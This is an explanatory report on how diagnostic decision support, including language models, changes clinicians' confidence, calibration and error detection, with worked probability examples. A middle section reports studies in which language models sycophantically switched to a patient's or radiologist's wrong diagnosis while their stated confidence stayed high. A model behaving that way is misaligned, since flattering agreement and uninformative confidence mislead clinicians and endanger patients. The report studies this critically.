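# How Diagnostic Decision Support Changes Clinicians' Confidence and Calibration

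## What confidence and calibration mean and how they are measured

Diagnostic decision support is any system that gives a clinician possible diagnoses for a particular patient, or evidence relevant to them. The system uses symptoms, signs and test results from the clinician or the patient's electronic record, and the clinician decides what to do with its suggestions. Computer systems that support clinical decisions date from the 1970s, according to *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, and *Beyond the threshold* describes diagnosis as one of their earliest uses. The early programs compared a patient's findings with a computerised store of medical knowledge. Newer systems include software that marks suspicious areas on scans, and language models, AI systems trained on text, which can read a case description and suggest diagnoses in ordinary language.

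Diagnostic support can appear automatically (push) or only when the clinician asks for it (pull). With a typical pull system, the doctor gathers information, types it in and reads a list of suggestions. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, point out that the doctor must first notice that advice would help. They cite a trial of Isabel, a pull system, in which junior doctors treating children sought and read its advice only about 2% of the time.

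Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has used the same decision support tool both on request and automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version in which clinicians clicked a button to get a language model's comments on the visit. They used it in about 60% of visits. In the second version, the model checked the record in the background each time the clinician finished a key field, such as the diagnosis. A green tick meant no concern, a yellow bell marked advice that the clinician could open or ignore, and a red pop-up held up the visit until the clinician acknowledged it. Clinicians no longer had to feel unsure and ask for advice to receive it. However, the alerts demanded their attention, and Penda had to tune the thresholds because clinicians may begin to ignore alerts that come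 too often.

Hazan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer’s disease*, treat confidence as the clinician's judgement of how adequate their own knowledge is, and argue that it affects whether they look for more information, how long they analyse it and when they settle on a diagnosis. Too much confidence can lead to error, and too little to delay or needless tests. Confidence also affects how clinicians use advice. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* cites a study in which people with more confidence in themselves were less likely to follow wrong AI advice, though this helps only if their own initial judgement was right.

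### Calibration and discrimination

In this report, confidence is a clinician's own rating of how likely a diagnosis is to be right. Calibration is how closely that rating matches the share of diagnoses that are right. If a well-calibrated clinician rates a hundred diagnoses at 70%, about seventy are correct. A clinician whose confidence exceeds their accuracy is overconfident, and one whose confidence falls below it is underconfident. Discrimination is how much higher a clinician's confidence is for right diagnoses than for wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition* that researchers often conflate discrimination with calibration.

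Each has a simple formula:

Overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

Discrimination = mean confidence when right − mean confidence when wrong

A negative result from the first formula means underconfidence. Suppose two doctors each diagnose ten cases and get six right. Doctor A reports 60% confidence every time. Doctor B reports 90% for each right diagnosis and 70% for each wrong one, for a mean of (6 × 90 + 4 × 70) / 10, or 82%.

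| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Mean confidence | 60% | 82% |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | 0 | +22 points |
| Confidence when right minus when wrong | 0 | +20 points |

Doctor A is calibrated but does not discriminate, so A's ratings don't help identify which four diagnoses are wrong. Doctor B's ratings completely separate the four errors from the correct diagnoses, so if B consulted a tool whenever confidence fell below 80%, B would consult it on exactly those four cases. But B may well feel sure enough at 70% to carry on without help, and then B's good discrimination would not help.

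*Physicians’ metacognition in medical decision-making* (Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues, 2025) applied both formulas to 52 physicians in France, who judged whether 60 written headache cases needed urgent investigation. Mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 8.9 points, and the median physician was 4.0 points more confident when right than when wrong.

The first formula can hide miscalibration because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A doctor who says 90% on five cases and 30% on five others, and gets three right in each group, has a mean confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 60%. The formula gives zero, even though each rating is off by 30 percentage points. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) found opposite errors in practice. Radiologists were generally underconfident when they wrote "possibly" in a report and overconfident when they wrote "likely".

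Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing each level of confidence with the share of right answers at that level. The index that Fleming and Lau give for this is

C = (1/N) × Σ Nⱼ(fⱼ − cⱼ)²

where N is the number of answers, Nⱼ the number at confidence level j, fⱼ the stated confidence and cⱼ the share that were right. Zero is perfect. Doctor A scores 0 and Doctor B 0.202, mostly because B said 70% four times and was wrong each time.

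A related measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) across all cases, so lower is better. It combines calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Doctor B scores slightly better than Doctor A, 0.202 against 0.24, because B's ability to tell them apart more than makes up for B's overconfidence.

Averaging the gaps between confidence and outcome without squaring them can give an overconfident doctor a lower error than a well-calibrated one. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) uses this mean absolute gap as the calibration error in its trial. On that definition, Doctor A, who is perfectly calibrated, has an error of 0.48, while a doctor with the same six right answers who says 100% every time has an error of 0.40. Raising the rating lowers this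 error for any doctor who gives the same rating throughout and gets more than half the cases right, so a fall in the error after advice need not mean better calibration.

Papers also name these measures inconsistently. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a study of radiologists, calls the difference between mean confidence and accuracy "net confidence", while *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* calls it the over–under index. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) uses "confidence bias" to mean confidence when right minus confidence when wrong, which is discrimination. It uses "confidence calibration" to mean the accuracy of high-confidence answers minus that of low-confidence answers, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration.

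Discrimination also depends on how hard the task is. Someone who is guessing cannot tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones, and as Fleming and Lau explain, the same person will seem to have better insight on easy tasks than on hard ones. A decision support tool that makes cases easier may therefore raise discrimination without any change in the doctor's self-knowledge. Fleming and Lau favour a measure that compares a person's discrimination with that of an ideal judge of equal accuracy, where a score of 1 is ideal. Lakhlifi and colleagues found an average of about 0.6, but few studies of diagnostic advice use this kind of measure.

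### The usual experiment

Most experiments use vignettes, which are written or simulated patient cases with a known correct diagnosis. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* (Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to study overconfidence as giving clinicians a series of cases and asking after each one how confident they are. In studies of decision support, clinicians diagnose each case and rate their confidence, then do both again after seeing the system's suggestion.

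What a study can detect depends on the details of this procedure. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, participants diagnosed ten vignettes and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's conclusion. Those who disagreed with the AI could revise their diagnosis and rate their confidence again. Those who agreed went straight to the next case without a second rating, so the experiment cannot show how confidence changes under false confirmation, where a tool agrees with a clinician's wrong diagnosis.

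Measuring calibration also requires knowing the correct diagnosis, which is not always possible in medicine. Kostopoulou and colleagues wrote nine cases that each had only one correct diagnosis, though a more common condition could explain some of the symptoms. In one case, a patient with chest pain had a pulmonary embolism, which a doctor might mistake for a chest infection. Lakhlifi and colleagues scored answers to their headache cases against official guidelines, then repeated the check using the majority of physicians' answer as the standard, and found little difference. With real patients, the correct diagnosis may emerge late or never, and researchers can then measure confidence but not whether it was warranted.

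A test of calibration must include some wrong suggestions, because a doctor who blindly believes a tool that is always right will look both accurate and well calibrated. In the experiment by Kostopoulou and colleagues, the full lists of suggestions averaged 17 diagnoses and always included the correct one. This suited their aim of testing whether early reminders improve accuracy, but it does not show how doctors respond to a list that omits the correct diagnosis. The scoping review of AI-assisted decisions found thirteen studies that separated correct from incorrect advice. Incorrect advice often lowered diagnostic performance, and it lowered users' confidence in two of the studies, with one exception.

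Researchers then need to split the results, both by whether the suggestion was right and by whether the doctor was. A doctor may become surer when the suggestion agrees with their diagnosis, which is justified if they are right but harmful if they are wrong, and an average over both cases hides the harm. *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, which tested feedback rather than a diagnostic tool, found no significant effect on the residents' overall gap between confidence and accuracy. On correctly diagnosed cases, though, residents who received feedback were more underconfident than the others (−0.35 against −0.25), while on wrongly diagnosed cases the researchers detected no effect. The informative part of these split figures is the comparison between groups, since any confidence at all in a wrong diagnosis counts as overconfidence.

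The last requirement is a control group that reviews each case again without advice, because people may change their minds or grow more confident simply by returning to a case. When Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues (2006) tested Isabel in *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, they partly addressed this by hiding the case text once a participant had submitted a first set of decisions. Participants could still reconsider their decisions, however, and the study had no group that did so without advice. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of trainee radiologists reading mammograms, also lacked such a group. After seeing the AI output, the trainees changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings but their classification in only 9.7%. The researchers accept that they cannot attribute the rise in confidence to the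 AI alone, since repeat reading could also have produced it.

Even a well-controlled before-and-after experiment tests advice only after the clinician has committed to a diagnosis. Kostopoulou and colleagues randomly assigned 297 general practitioners to no suggestions, suggestions before they gathered information, or suggestions after a first diagnosis. Accuracy was 63% without suggestions, 69% with early ones, and 65% with late ones. The researchers could not reliably distinguish the effect of late suggestions from no support. A before-and-after experiment may therefore understate what the same advice would do if it came earlier.

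### Rating scales and average confidence

Many studies measure confidence on a 4-, 5- or 10-point scale, but these ratings are not probabilities. Fleming and Lau observe that a rating of "4" means little outside the experiment, whereas researchers can check a stated probability of 0.7 against how often the person is right. People also use scales differently. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* quotes an early observation that some people are nearly always fairly confident and others seldom are. According to the paper, calling someone overconfident is meaningful only if we assume that people use their ratings to report a probability of being right.

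Researchers often make that assumption when they rescale ratings. The rare-disease trial converted a 5-point scale to a range from 0 to 1, and *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* computed the over–under index from ratings between 0 and 10. The choice of conversion can determine whether a doctor is classed as overconfident or underconfident. A 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 80% if it is divided by 5, but 75% if 1 is set to 0% and 5 to 100%. A doctor who always marks 4 and is right 78% of the time is therefore slightly overconfident by the first method and slightly underconfident by the second.

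Lakhlifi and colleagues tried to anchor their confidence scale better. Their physicians chose between two options, so a guess would be right half the time. The physicians marked their confidence on a line from a random decision to complete certainty, which the researchers coded as 50% to 100%. The ends of the line have clear meanings, but the values between them are the researchers' interpretation because the line showed no numbers.

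Discrimination can be measured better than calibration on a crude scale, because it depends only on whether a doctor tends to rate right diagnoses higher than wrong ones. Fleming and Lau describe a method that treats each point on the scale in turn as the border between low and high confidence, and counts how many right and wrong answers fall above it. A general habit of giving high ratings does not, in principle, affect the result. A study with a 5-point scale can therefore show whether confidence separates right diagnoses from wrong ones, but it provides much weaker grounds for calling doctors overconfident.

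Some studies report only that average confidence went up, and count this as a benefit. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* had primary care physicians and medical students judge images of eardrums, and describes the rise in their mean confidence from 3.9 to 4.2 on a 6-point scale with the supposed AI's help as an improvement. Hazan and colleagues likewise cite a pooled 14% rise in clinicians' confidence as evidence that spinal fluid tests for Alzheimer's disease are useful. We can't judge the effect on calibration from either figure without knowing how accuracy changed. Suppose a doctor sees a set of suggestions and moves from 60% to 75% confidence on every case. If the doctor still gets six of ten right, they have gone from calibrated to overconfident by 15 points. If the suggestions bring them from six to eight right out of ten, the same rise in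 confidence leaves them underconfident by 5 points.

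## How much a suggestion should change confidence

A suggestion is evidence about whether the clinician's diagnosis is right. Its strength depends on how accurate the clinician and the tool are, and on how often they are both wrong about the same case. In simple cases, probability theory gives the exact confidence a clinician should have after seeing the suggestion, and experiments can compare clinicians' actual confidence with that figure.

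### What agreement and disagreement are worth

Suppose a clinician has to choose between two diagnoses, such as a benign or a malignant mole, and is right 65% of the time while the tool is right 82% of the time, as in an experiment with skin images described later. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the tool is right 82% of the time whether or not the clinician is.

In 1,000 cases, the clinician and the tool are both right in 533 (0.65 × 0.82) and both wrong in 63 (0.35 × 0.18). Because there are only two possible diagnoses, they give the same answer when both are wrong. They therefore agree in 596 cases, and the clinician is right in 533 of them, or 89%. In the other 404 cases they disagree, and the clinician is right in 117 (29%) and the tool in 287 (71%).

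Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same results in a form that is easier to reuse:

Odds after = odds before × (chance of this suggestion if the clinician is right ÷ chance of it if the clinician is wrong)

The clinician starts with odds of 65 to 35, or 1.86. A suggestion that agrees with the clinician multiplies these odds by 0.82 / 0.18, or 4.56, to 8.46, which is a probability of 89%. A suggestion that disagrees divides them by 4.56, to 0.41, which is a probability of 29%.

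The right change in confidence also depends on the clinician's initial confidence. Agreement with this tool should raise a clinician's confidence from 50% to 82%, but from 90% to only 98%. A small rise among confident clinicians in an experiment therefore does not necessarily mean that they ignored the advice.

If the clinician in the example adopts the tool's answer at every disagreement, accuracy rises from 65% to 82%, and average confidence should rise by the same 17 points. Confidence should rise by 24 points when the tool agrees with the clinician, but a clinician who switches should be only 71% sure of the new diagnosis, 6 points more than they were of the old one.

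The 89% is an average over the two possible diagnoses, and it can mislead when one of them is rare. Suppose only 5% of moles are malignant, and the clinician and the tool are each as accurate on malignant moles as on benign ones. When both say "benign", they are right more than 99% of the time, but when both say "malignant", they are right only about 31% of the time, because false alarms from the many benign moles outnumber the real cancers. A tool's published accuracy may not reveal this problem. The doctoral thesis *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, 2025) cites a review of skin cancer algorithms that found only two studies with data from clinical settings where the disease was uncommon.

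### Shared errors

The assumption of independence matters a lot. Suppose the clinician is still right 65% of the time and the tool 82%, but both are wrong in 15% of cases instead of 6%.

| In 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 533 | 620 |
| Both wrong | 63 | 150 |
| Only the clinician right | 117 | 30 |
| Only the tool right | 287 | 200 |
| Clinician right after agreement | 89% | 81% |
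| Clinician right after disagreement | 29% | 13% |

When the clinician and the tool agree, they are now right about 81% of the time, slightly less often than the tool alone, but disagreement is stronger evidence than before that the clinician is wrong. This is a severe case, since a tool that errs 18% of the time can't share errors with the clinician on more than 18% of cases, but some shared error seems to be normal.

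Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, published counts that can be used to check whether physicians and a language model make errors independently. They gave 46 physicians multiple-choice questions in dermatology and then showed them the model's answer with its sources. The physicians' first answers were wrong in 215 of 736 decisions, and the model's answers were wrong in 92. If these errors were independent, both would have been wrong about 27 times (3.7%), but both were wrong 44 times (6.0%). The model was wrong on 20% of the decisions that physicians got wrong and 9% of those they got right. The physicians and the model may sometimes have picked different wrong options, so they agreed on a wrong answer in at most 6.0% of decisions.

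One reason a tool and a clinician can make the same error is that some cases mislead both. A pulmonary embolism that looks like a chest infection may fool both for the same reason. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested language models at five points in the conversation between a triage nurse and a patient, and found that evidence beyond the patient's opening complaint did not improve the models' assessment of urgency. Clinicians also tend to rely too much on early information, so a misleading opening complaint can affect them too.

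The patient's own theory can have a similar effect. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), language models dropped their leading diagnosis for a patient's mistaken one in 23.2% of cases, and in 32.1% when the patient's belief was close to the correct diagnosis. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* likewise found that six models became markedly less accurate when simulated patients gave biased accounts, which a clinician interviewing the same patients would also hear.

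Missing data cause shared errors too. Many tools work from what the clinician has recorded, so if the clinician never asked about a recent operation, the tool has no record of it either. Errors should overlap less when the clinician and the tool use different evidence. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe an imaginary tool that relies mainly on a scan, while the doctor can also see how ill the patient looks and hear what worries them. They argue that a clinician and an AI system count as independent sources if they track different indicators.

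### Language models that follow the clinician

Language models add a further cause, because a clinician can type in a working diagnosis along with the case. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, built a system in which the clinician and a language model were each supposed to analyse a case independently before the model compared their answers. Some clinicians saw the model's analysis first, while others entered their own first, and the model had access to what they entered.

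The researchers later checked 58 cases for overlap. When the model went first, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of cases, even though the clinician had seen the list before answering. When the model went second, the figure was 48%. This unplanned analysis of a small sample measured overlap rather than shared mistakes, but it suggests that much of the agreement came from the clinician's own input.

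In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) gave five language models 200 cases, first without a hint and then, in a new session, with a statement that a radiologist considered the findings consistent with a particular wrong diagnosis. Average accuracy fell from 58.8% to 35.5%. The models' stated confidence fell much less, from 89.6% to 76.7%, and no longer differed detectably between right and wrong answers, so a clinician could not have used it to tell which answers were wrong.

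The hint also affected cases that the models got wrong without it. When the prompt included the radiologist's supposed opinion, ChatGPT gave the suggested diagnosis in about 44% of the cases it had missed without a hint. A clinician and a tool that would have given different wrong answers can therefore sometimes end up agreeing. The test used models from March 2026 with their reasoning modes switched off, and every hint was wrong, whereas a real clinician's working diagnosis is often right. But agreement is still uninformative when the tool is only following a correct hint. A tool that always repeated the clinician's diagnosis would agree whether the clinician was right or wrong, so the clinician's confidence should stay at 65%. If the tool from the first example repeated the clinician's diagnosis in 30% of cases and reached its own diagnosis independently in the rest, agreement should raise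 the clinician's confidence to about 79%.

A model may also answer as if a diagnosis were correct when the question only implies it. Physicians who reviewed model answers for *MedRedFlag* (2026) noted that when a question assumed a diagnosis such as lymphoma, the model discussed lymphoma without first asking more broadly about symptoms. A clinician who wants an independent check would therefore do better to enter the findings without the suspected diagnosis.

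### More than two possible diagnoses

Most diagnoses involve more than two possible answers, so a clinician and a tool are less likely to agree on a wrong one by chance. Suppose there are five possible wrong diagnoses, all equally likely to be chosen, and errors are again independent. The clinician and the tool are still both wrong in 63 of 1,000 cases, but they choose the same wrong diagnosis in only about 13 of them. When they agree, their diagnosis is therefore correct about 98% of the time.

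Some wrong diagnoses are usually more tempting than others, though. If one of the five wrong diagnoses accounts for 80% of the clinician's errors and 80% of the tool's, the two will agree on a wrong diagnosis in about 41 cases, and a diagnosis they agree on will be correct 93% of the time. A long list of possible diagnoses therefore protects less against shared errors when a case has an obvious but wrong answer, which is also when a second opinion would be most useful.

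When there are more than two possible diagnoses, the clinician and the tool can disagree and both be wrong. With five equally tempting wrong diagnoses, the clinician is right in 26% of disagreements, the tool in 63%, and neither in 11%. Pozzi and colleagues criticise earlier proposals for assuming that one of the two must be right. A clinician may do better to repeat a test or look for a third explanation than to choose between the two answers.

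The calculation also assumes that the tool gives a single diagnosis. Many tools give a list, and finding one's own diagnosis on a long list is only weak evidence that it is correct. Suppose a list includes the clinician's diagnosis 95% of the time when that diagnosis is right, and 60% of the time when it is wrong, because plausible errors tend to appear there too. A clinician who was 65% confident should become only about 75% confident after seeing their diagnosis on the list.

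### When to override the tool

When a clinician and a tool disagree in a two-way choice, exactly one of them is right. Let p be the clinician's true chance of being right in this kind of case, and q the tool's. If their errors are independent, the clinician should keep their own answer only if

p(1 − q) > q(1 − p)

Let p be the clinician's chance of being right and q the tool's, and assume their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the clinician should override the tool only if p(1 − q), the chance that only the clinician is right, is greater than q(1 − p), the chance that only the tool is right. This simplifies to p > q, so the clinician should override the tool only when their own chance of being right is higher than the tool's.

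A clinician who is less accurate than the tool on average can still gain from this rule. Suppose a clinician is right 90% of the time in half of all cases and 40% of the time in the other half, for an average of 65%. By overriding the tool in the first half and accepting its answer in the second, the clinician would be right 86% of the time, compared with 82% for the tool alone. The clinician has to know which cases are which to do this, and confidence could help.

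Overconfidence breaks the rule. Take a clinician who says 90% but is right only 70% of the time. Since 90% is more than 82%, the clinician overrides the tool, and expects to be right in about 66% of these disagreements. The true figure is

(0.70 × 0.18) / (0.70 × 0.18 + 0.30 × 0.82) = 34%

The clinician's estimate of the odds is almost the reverse of the true odds. If they keep their own diagnosis every time, the tool does not improve their 70% accuracy. An underconfident clinician, who says 70% but is right 90% of the time, will instead accept the tool's diagnosis when the two disagree, and in about two-thirds of those cases will give up a correct diagnosis of their own.

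Applying the rule also requires knowing the tool's accuracy for the case at hand, which may differ from its overall accuracy. If a tool does better on cases that clinicians find easy, a clinician who feels sure should expect it to be right more than 82% of the time, so the clinician's own chance of being right must be higher to justify overriding it. The experiments have to establish whether clinicians' confidence is good enough to apply the rule.

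### False confirmation and the second-opinion debate

*AI and XAI Second Opinion* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) divides the errors clinicians can make with a tool into three types. In a true conflict error, the tool is right, but the clinician is wrong and rejects its advice. In a false conflict error, the clinician is right at first but switches to the tool's wrong answer. In false confirmation, both are wrong and agree. In the independent example above, the 1,000 cases include 287 opportunities for a true conflict error, 117 for a false conflict error, and 63 false confirmations.

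*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) responds to a debate about whether AI can replace a second doctor's opinion. Kempt and Nagel argue that doctors who disagree can settle the matter by exchanging reasons, but that a doctor can't do this with an AI system because it does not offer reasons of the required kind and cannot take responsibility. They compare disagreement with an AI to disagreement with a respected colleague who dies before explaining why. They therefore propose a "rule of disagreement", under which another doctor must give an opinion if the AI contradicts the first doctor's diagnosis, but nobody needs to do anything further if the AI confirms it.

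Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reply that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement. The doctor and the AI may reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and a doctor who doesn't know the AI's reasons can't tell whether its output supports their own conclusion. It would follow that a second doctor should also review the cases where doctor and AI agree. Rosenbacke and colleagues present this as Jongsma and Sand's recommendation, but Jongsma and Sand treat it as a possible reason to reject the rule, since reviewing every case would cancel the time AI was supposed to save. They point instead to more interpretable systems and better training for doctors.

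Which side the numbers support depends on how often the clinician and the tool make the same errors. In both columns of the table, the tool makes 180 errors per 1,000 cases. If its errors are independent of the clinician's, 117 of them lead to disagreements, where Kempt and Nagel's rule would bring in another doctor, and 63 go undetected because the clinician agrees. If the errors are heavily shared, only 30 lead to disagreements and 150 go undetected. An agreed diagnosis is then wrong 19% of the time, while taking the tool's answer after a disagreement would be wrong 13% of the time, so the rule would send the second doctor to the safer group of cases. Even so, 150 undetected errors are far fewer than the 350 the clinician would make alone, so the rule could still be better than having no second opinion.

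Rosenbacke and colleagues estimate how common false confirmation is by multiplying the clinician's error rate by the tool's, and conclude that it would probably reduce diagnostic accuracy by between 5% and 30%. The top of that range seems too high. It requires one party to be right 40% of the time and the other 50%, whereas the lowest accuracies they cite from earlier reviews, 53% for physicians and 55% for AI, give 21%. Their formula also assumes that the clinician and the tool err independently, which makes the estimate too low when they tend to err on the same cases. It counts any two wrong answers as agreement, which makes the estimate too high when there are many possible diagnoses. False confirmation also does not lower accuracy below what the clinician would have achieved alone, because the clinician was already wrong. The harm is that the error goes uncorrected and the clinician may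 become surer of it.

Rosenbacke's thesis describes a small study of how physicians react to an AI's diagnoses. Eleven physicians judged whether ten children would have recurrent ear infections, first alone, then with an AI's answer, and then with an explanation of that answer. In 22% of the diagnoses, the AI agreed with a physician who was wrong, which is called false confirmation. The study can't show how common this is in practice, because the AI was designed to be wrong in 40% of cases. The physicians accepted the false confirmations almost without exception, and the explanations prompted questioning in only one of 48 cases. One physician said, "I don't change anything where I was right from the beginning," but had no way of knowing which diagnoses had been right.

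To the clinician, a false confirmation looks the same as a true one. When the model disagrees with the clinician, at least one of them is wrong, so the clinician has a reason to look again that agreement doesn't provide. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers after seeing the model's, all in cases where the model was right. They corrected none of their 44 wrong answers in cases where the model was also wrong.

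False confirmation can also increase trust in the tool. Another physician in Rosenbacke's study found the AI more credible when its list of risk factors matched their own. Trusting the AI more when it agrees is sensible if the physician is usually right, but agreement on an error raises trust just as much and may make the physician more willing to accept bad advice later. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) add that if experts favour advice that matches their own view, the AI no longer works as an independent check, because they may dismiss it when it could correct them.

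Rosenbacke and colleagues advise physicians to reach their own diagnosis before they consult the AI. Kempt and Nagel also worry, in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), that a physician who sees the machine's diagnosis first could adjust their own to fit it. Deciding first protects the physician's independence, but the results from Everett and colleagues suggest that the physician must also leave their diagnosis out of the prompt so that it doesn't influence the model's answer.

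Even when errors are independent, a justified rise in confidence can do harm. A clinician who goes from 65% to 89% confidence after every agreement is perfectly calibrated across the 596 agreements. But in 63 of them the diagnosis is wrong, and the clinician is now 24 percentage points more confident in it. If the clinician would have ordered another test at 65% but not at 89%, those 63 patients do not get a test that might have revealed the mistake.

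## Studies of unaided clinicians: does confidence show when help is needed?

Pull support, which clinicians must request, works only if they request it in the cases they are likely to get wrong. Researchers have tested whether clinicians are less confident in those cases by comparing their confidence with their accuracy when they diagnose without help.

### An experiment with difficult cases

In *Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?*, Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005) recruited 72 each of senior medical students, senior residents (doctors in specialist training) and faculty internists (internal medicine specialists at teaching hospitals). The researchers wrote two- to four-page summaries of 36 difficult cases, each with a definite correct diagnosis. Each participant read nine summaries, listed the possible diagnoses for each case, and rated how likely they would be to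 seek help at that point. The researchers treated willingness to go without help as confidence, and counted an answer as right if the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on the list.

Friedman explained in an interview for Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct* (2005) that the summaries often left out results, such as biopsies, that would have revealed the diagnosis. Participants listed the right diagnosis in only 40% of cases. Internists did so in 50% of cases and residents in 44%, which implies about 26% for students.

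Confidence matched correctness when clinicians were right and did not want help, or were wrong and did. This happened in 64% of the internists' cases, 63% of the residents' and 78% of the students'. Overconfidence accounted for 36% of the mismatches among internists, 41% among residents and 25% among students.

| Per 100 diagnoses | Students | Residents | Internists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, would not seek help | 10 | 22 | 27 |
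| Right, would seek help | 16 | 22 | 23 |
| Wrong, would seek help | 68 | 41 | 37 |
| Wrong, would not seek help | 6 | 15 | 13 |

In about one case in seven, residents and internists made a wrong diagnosis and did not want help. In all three groups, it was more common for participants to want help when their diagnosis was right than to not want help when it was wrong.

Some of the matches would occur by chance. The internists were right half the time and would have gone without help in 40% of cases. If they had picked those cases at random, confidence and correctness would still have matched in half of all cases. Friedman and colleagues used a statistic called kappa, which allows for this:

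κ = (observed match − chance match) / (1 − chance match)

A score of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means a perfect match. For internists, the formula gives (0.64 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.28. The published values are 0.285 for internists, 0.227 for residents, 0.349 for students and 0.314 for everyone together, which Friedman and colleagues call a mild association. They attribute the students' higher score to the students knowing that the cases were far beyond them.

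The researchers call participants underconfident if they wanted help with a diagnosis they had got right, but wanting help doesn't necessarily mean their confidence was lower than their accuracy warranted. A perfectly calibrated doctor who is 60% sure of a diagnosis will be right six times in ten and may sensibly want help every time. This scoring would count all six right answers as underconfidence. It also counts a doctor who lists the true diagnosis third as right, though that doctor has good reason to ask for help. The experiment is better evidence about who would ask for help than about whether doctors underrate themselves.

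Friedman's group published a preliminary analysis in 2001, with the same numbers of participants and cases. It measured the association with a rank correlation, which runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one) if we ignore the sign, which the coding reversed. The correlation was 0.106 overall, 0.121 for students, 0.103 for internists and 0.041 for residents, and all but the residents' figure were statistically significant. This analysis classed 17% of all cases as overconfident, whereas the 2005 figures work out at about 11%. Both analyses found underconfidence more common than overconfidence.

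The 2001 paper also argued for offering support both unprompted (push) and on request (pull). Clinicians with appropriate confidence will look things up only when they need to. Underconfident clinicians will look things up needlessly, and overconfident ones will make avoidable errors. Since the residents and internists often misjudged their own answers, the researchers concluded that a system designed to reduce errors could not rely on clinicians to request it.

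### Confidence on easier and harder cases

Meyer and Singh (2016) argue in *Calibrating how doctors think and seek information to minimise errors in diagnosis* that poor calibration is a major reason doctors stop gathering information too soon. They draw on an experiment by Meyer and colleagues (2013), in which 118 general internists from across the United States diagnosed two easier and two harder written cases. Each case unfolded in four stages, from the patient's history to the definitive test. At each stage, the internists gave up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

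In one study, physicians correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence, out of 10, was 7.2 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones. Accuracy fell by almost 50 percentage points, while confidence fell by less than one point. If we read the scale as a percentage, the physicians were overconfident by about 17 points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. The scale doesn't convert neatly into probabilities, but under any reasonable conversion, 6.4 is too high for an accuracy of 6%.

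Before the physicians saw the definitive test results, the researchers asked them what else they would want in order to make the diagnosis. More confident physicians asked for fewer additional tests. Harder cases led to more requests for reference material, but Scientific American's *Finding the Right Confidence Interval* notes that they did not lead to more requests for second opinions or referrals. The interest in reference material is mildly encouraging for pull support, because opening a diagnostic tool is more like consulting a reference book than calling a specialist.

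Meyer and Singh report that physicians tended to stay overconfident and keep their diagnoses even as test results arrived. They also report that physicians in academic settings were better calibrated than others, possibly because they teach and get faster feedback from specialists. All of Friedman's participants came from academic medical centres, so his results may be more favourable than results from ordinary practices would have been.

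Physicians correctly diagnosed only 5.8% of the two harder cases, which limits what the experiment can show. With 118 physicians and two cases each, that is about 14 correct diagnoses. The result is strong evidence that confidence can remain high on cases that mislead most doctors. It is much weaker evidence about whether the few who got a hard case right felt more confident than the many who got it wrong, and a pull system would need that difference.

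### Choosing when to think again

Another way to test self-knowledge is to let clinicians decide which diagnoses to revise. In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors* (2015), Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues had 47 residents diagnose 16 written cases quickly, then review each one and keep or change their answer. Half the residents could reread the full case, while the others saw only the main complaint and a photograph of the patient.

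The residents changed just 60 of 745 diagnoses. Sixteen went from wrong to right and three from right to wrong, which raised the number correct from 309 to 322. The diagnoses they changed had initially averaged 0.64 on a scale where 2 is correct, 1 partly correct and 0 wrong, while those they kept averaged 1.25. The residents therefore tended to doubt their less accurate diagnoses, but they corrected only 16 of the 436 that were wrong or partly correct.

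Overconfidence may not fully explain this low number. The residents did not rate their confidence, so we can't tell how often they suspected an error but had nothing better to suggest. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that residents who knew enough to solve a case did so the first time, while the others could not improve their answer by thinking longer. The residents also couldn't look anything up. A diagnostic tool could suggest a diagnosis they hadn't considered, so a second look with a tool might correct more errors than a second look alone. But residents would first have to doubt their diagnosis enough to open the tool.

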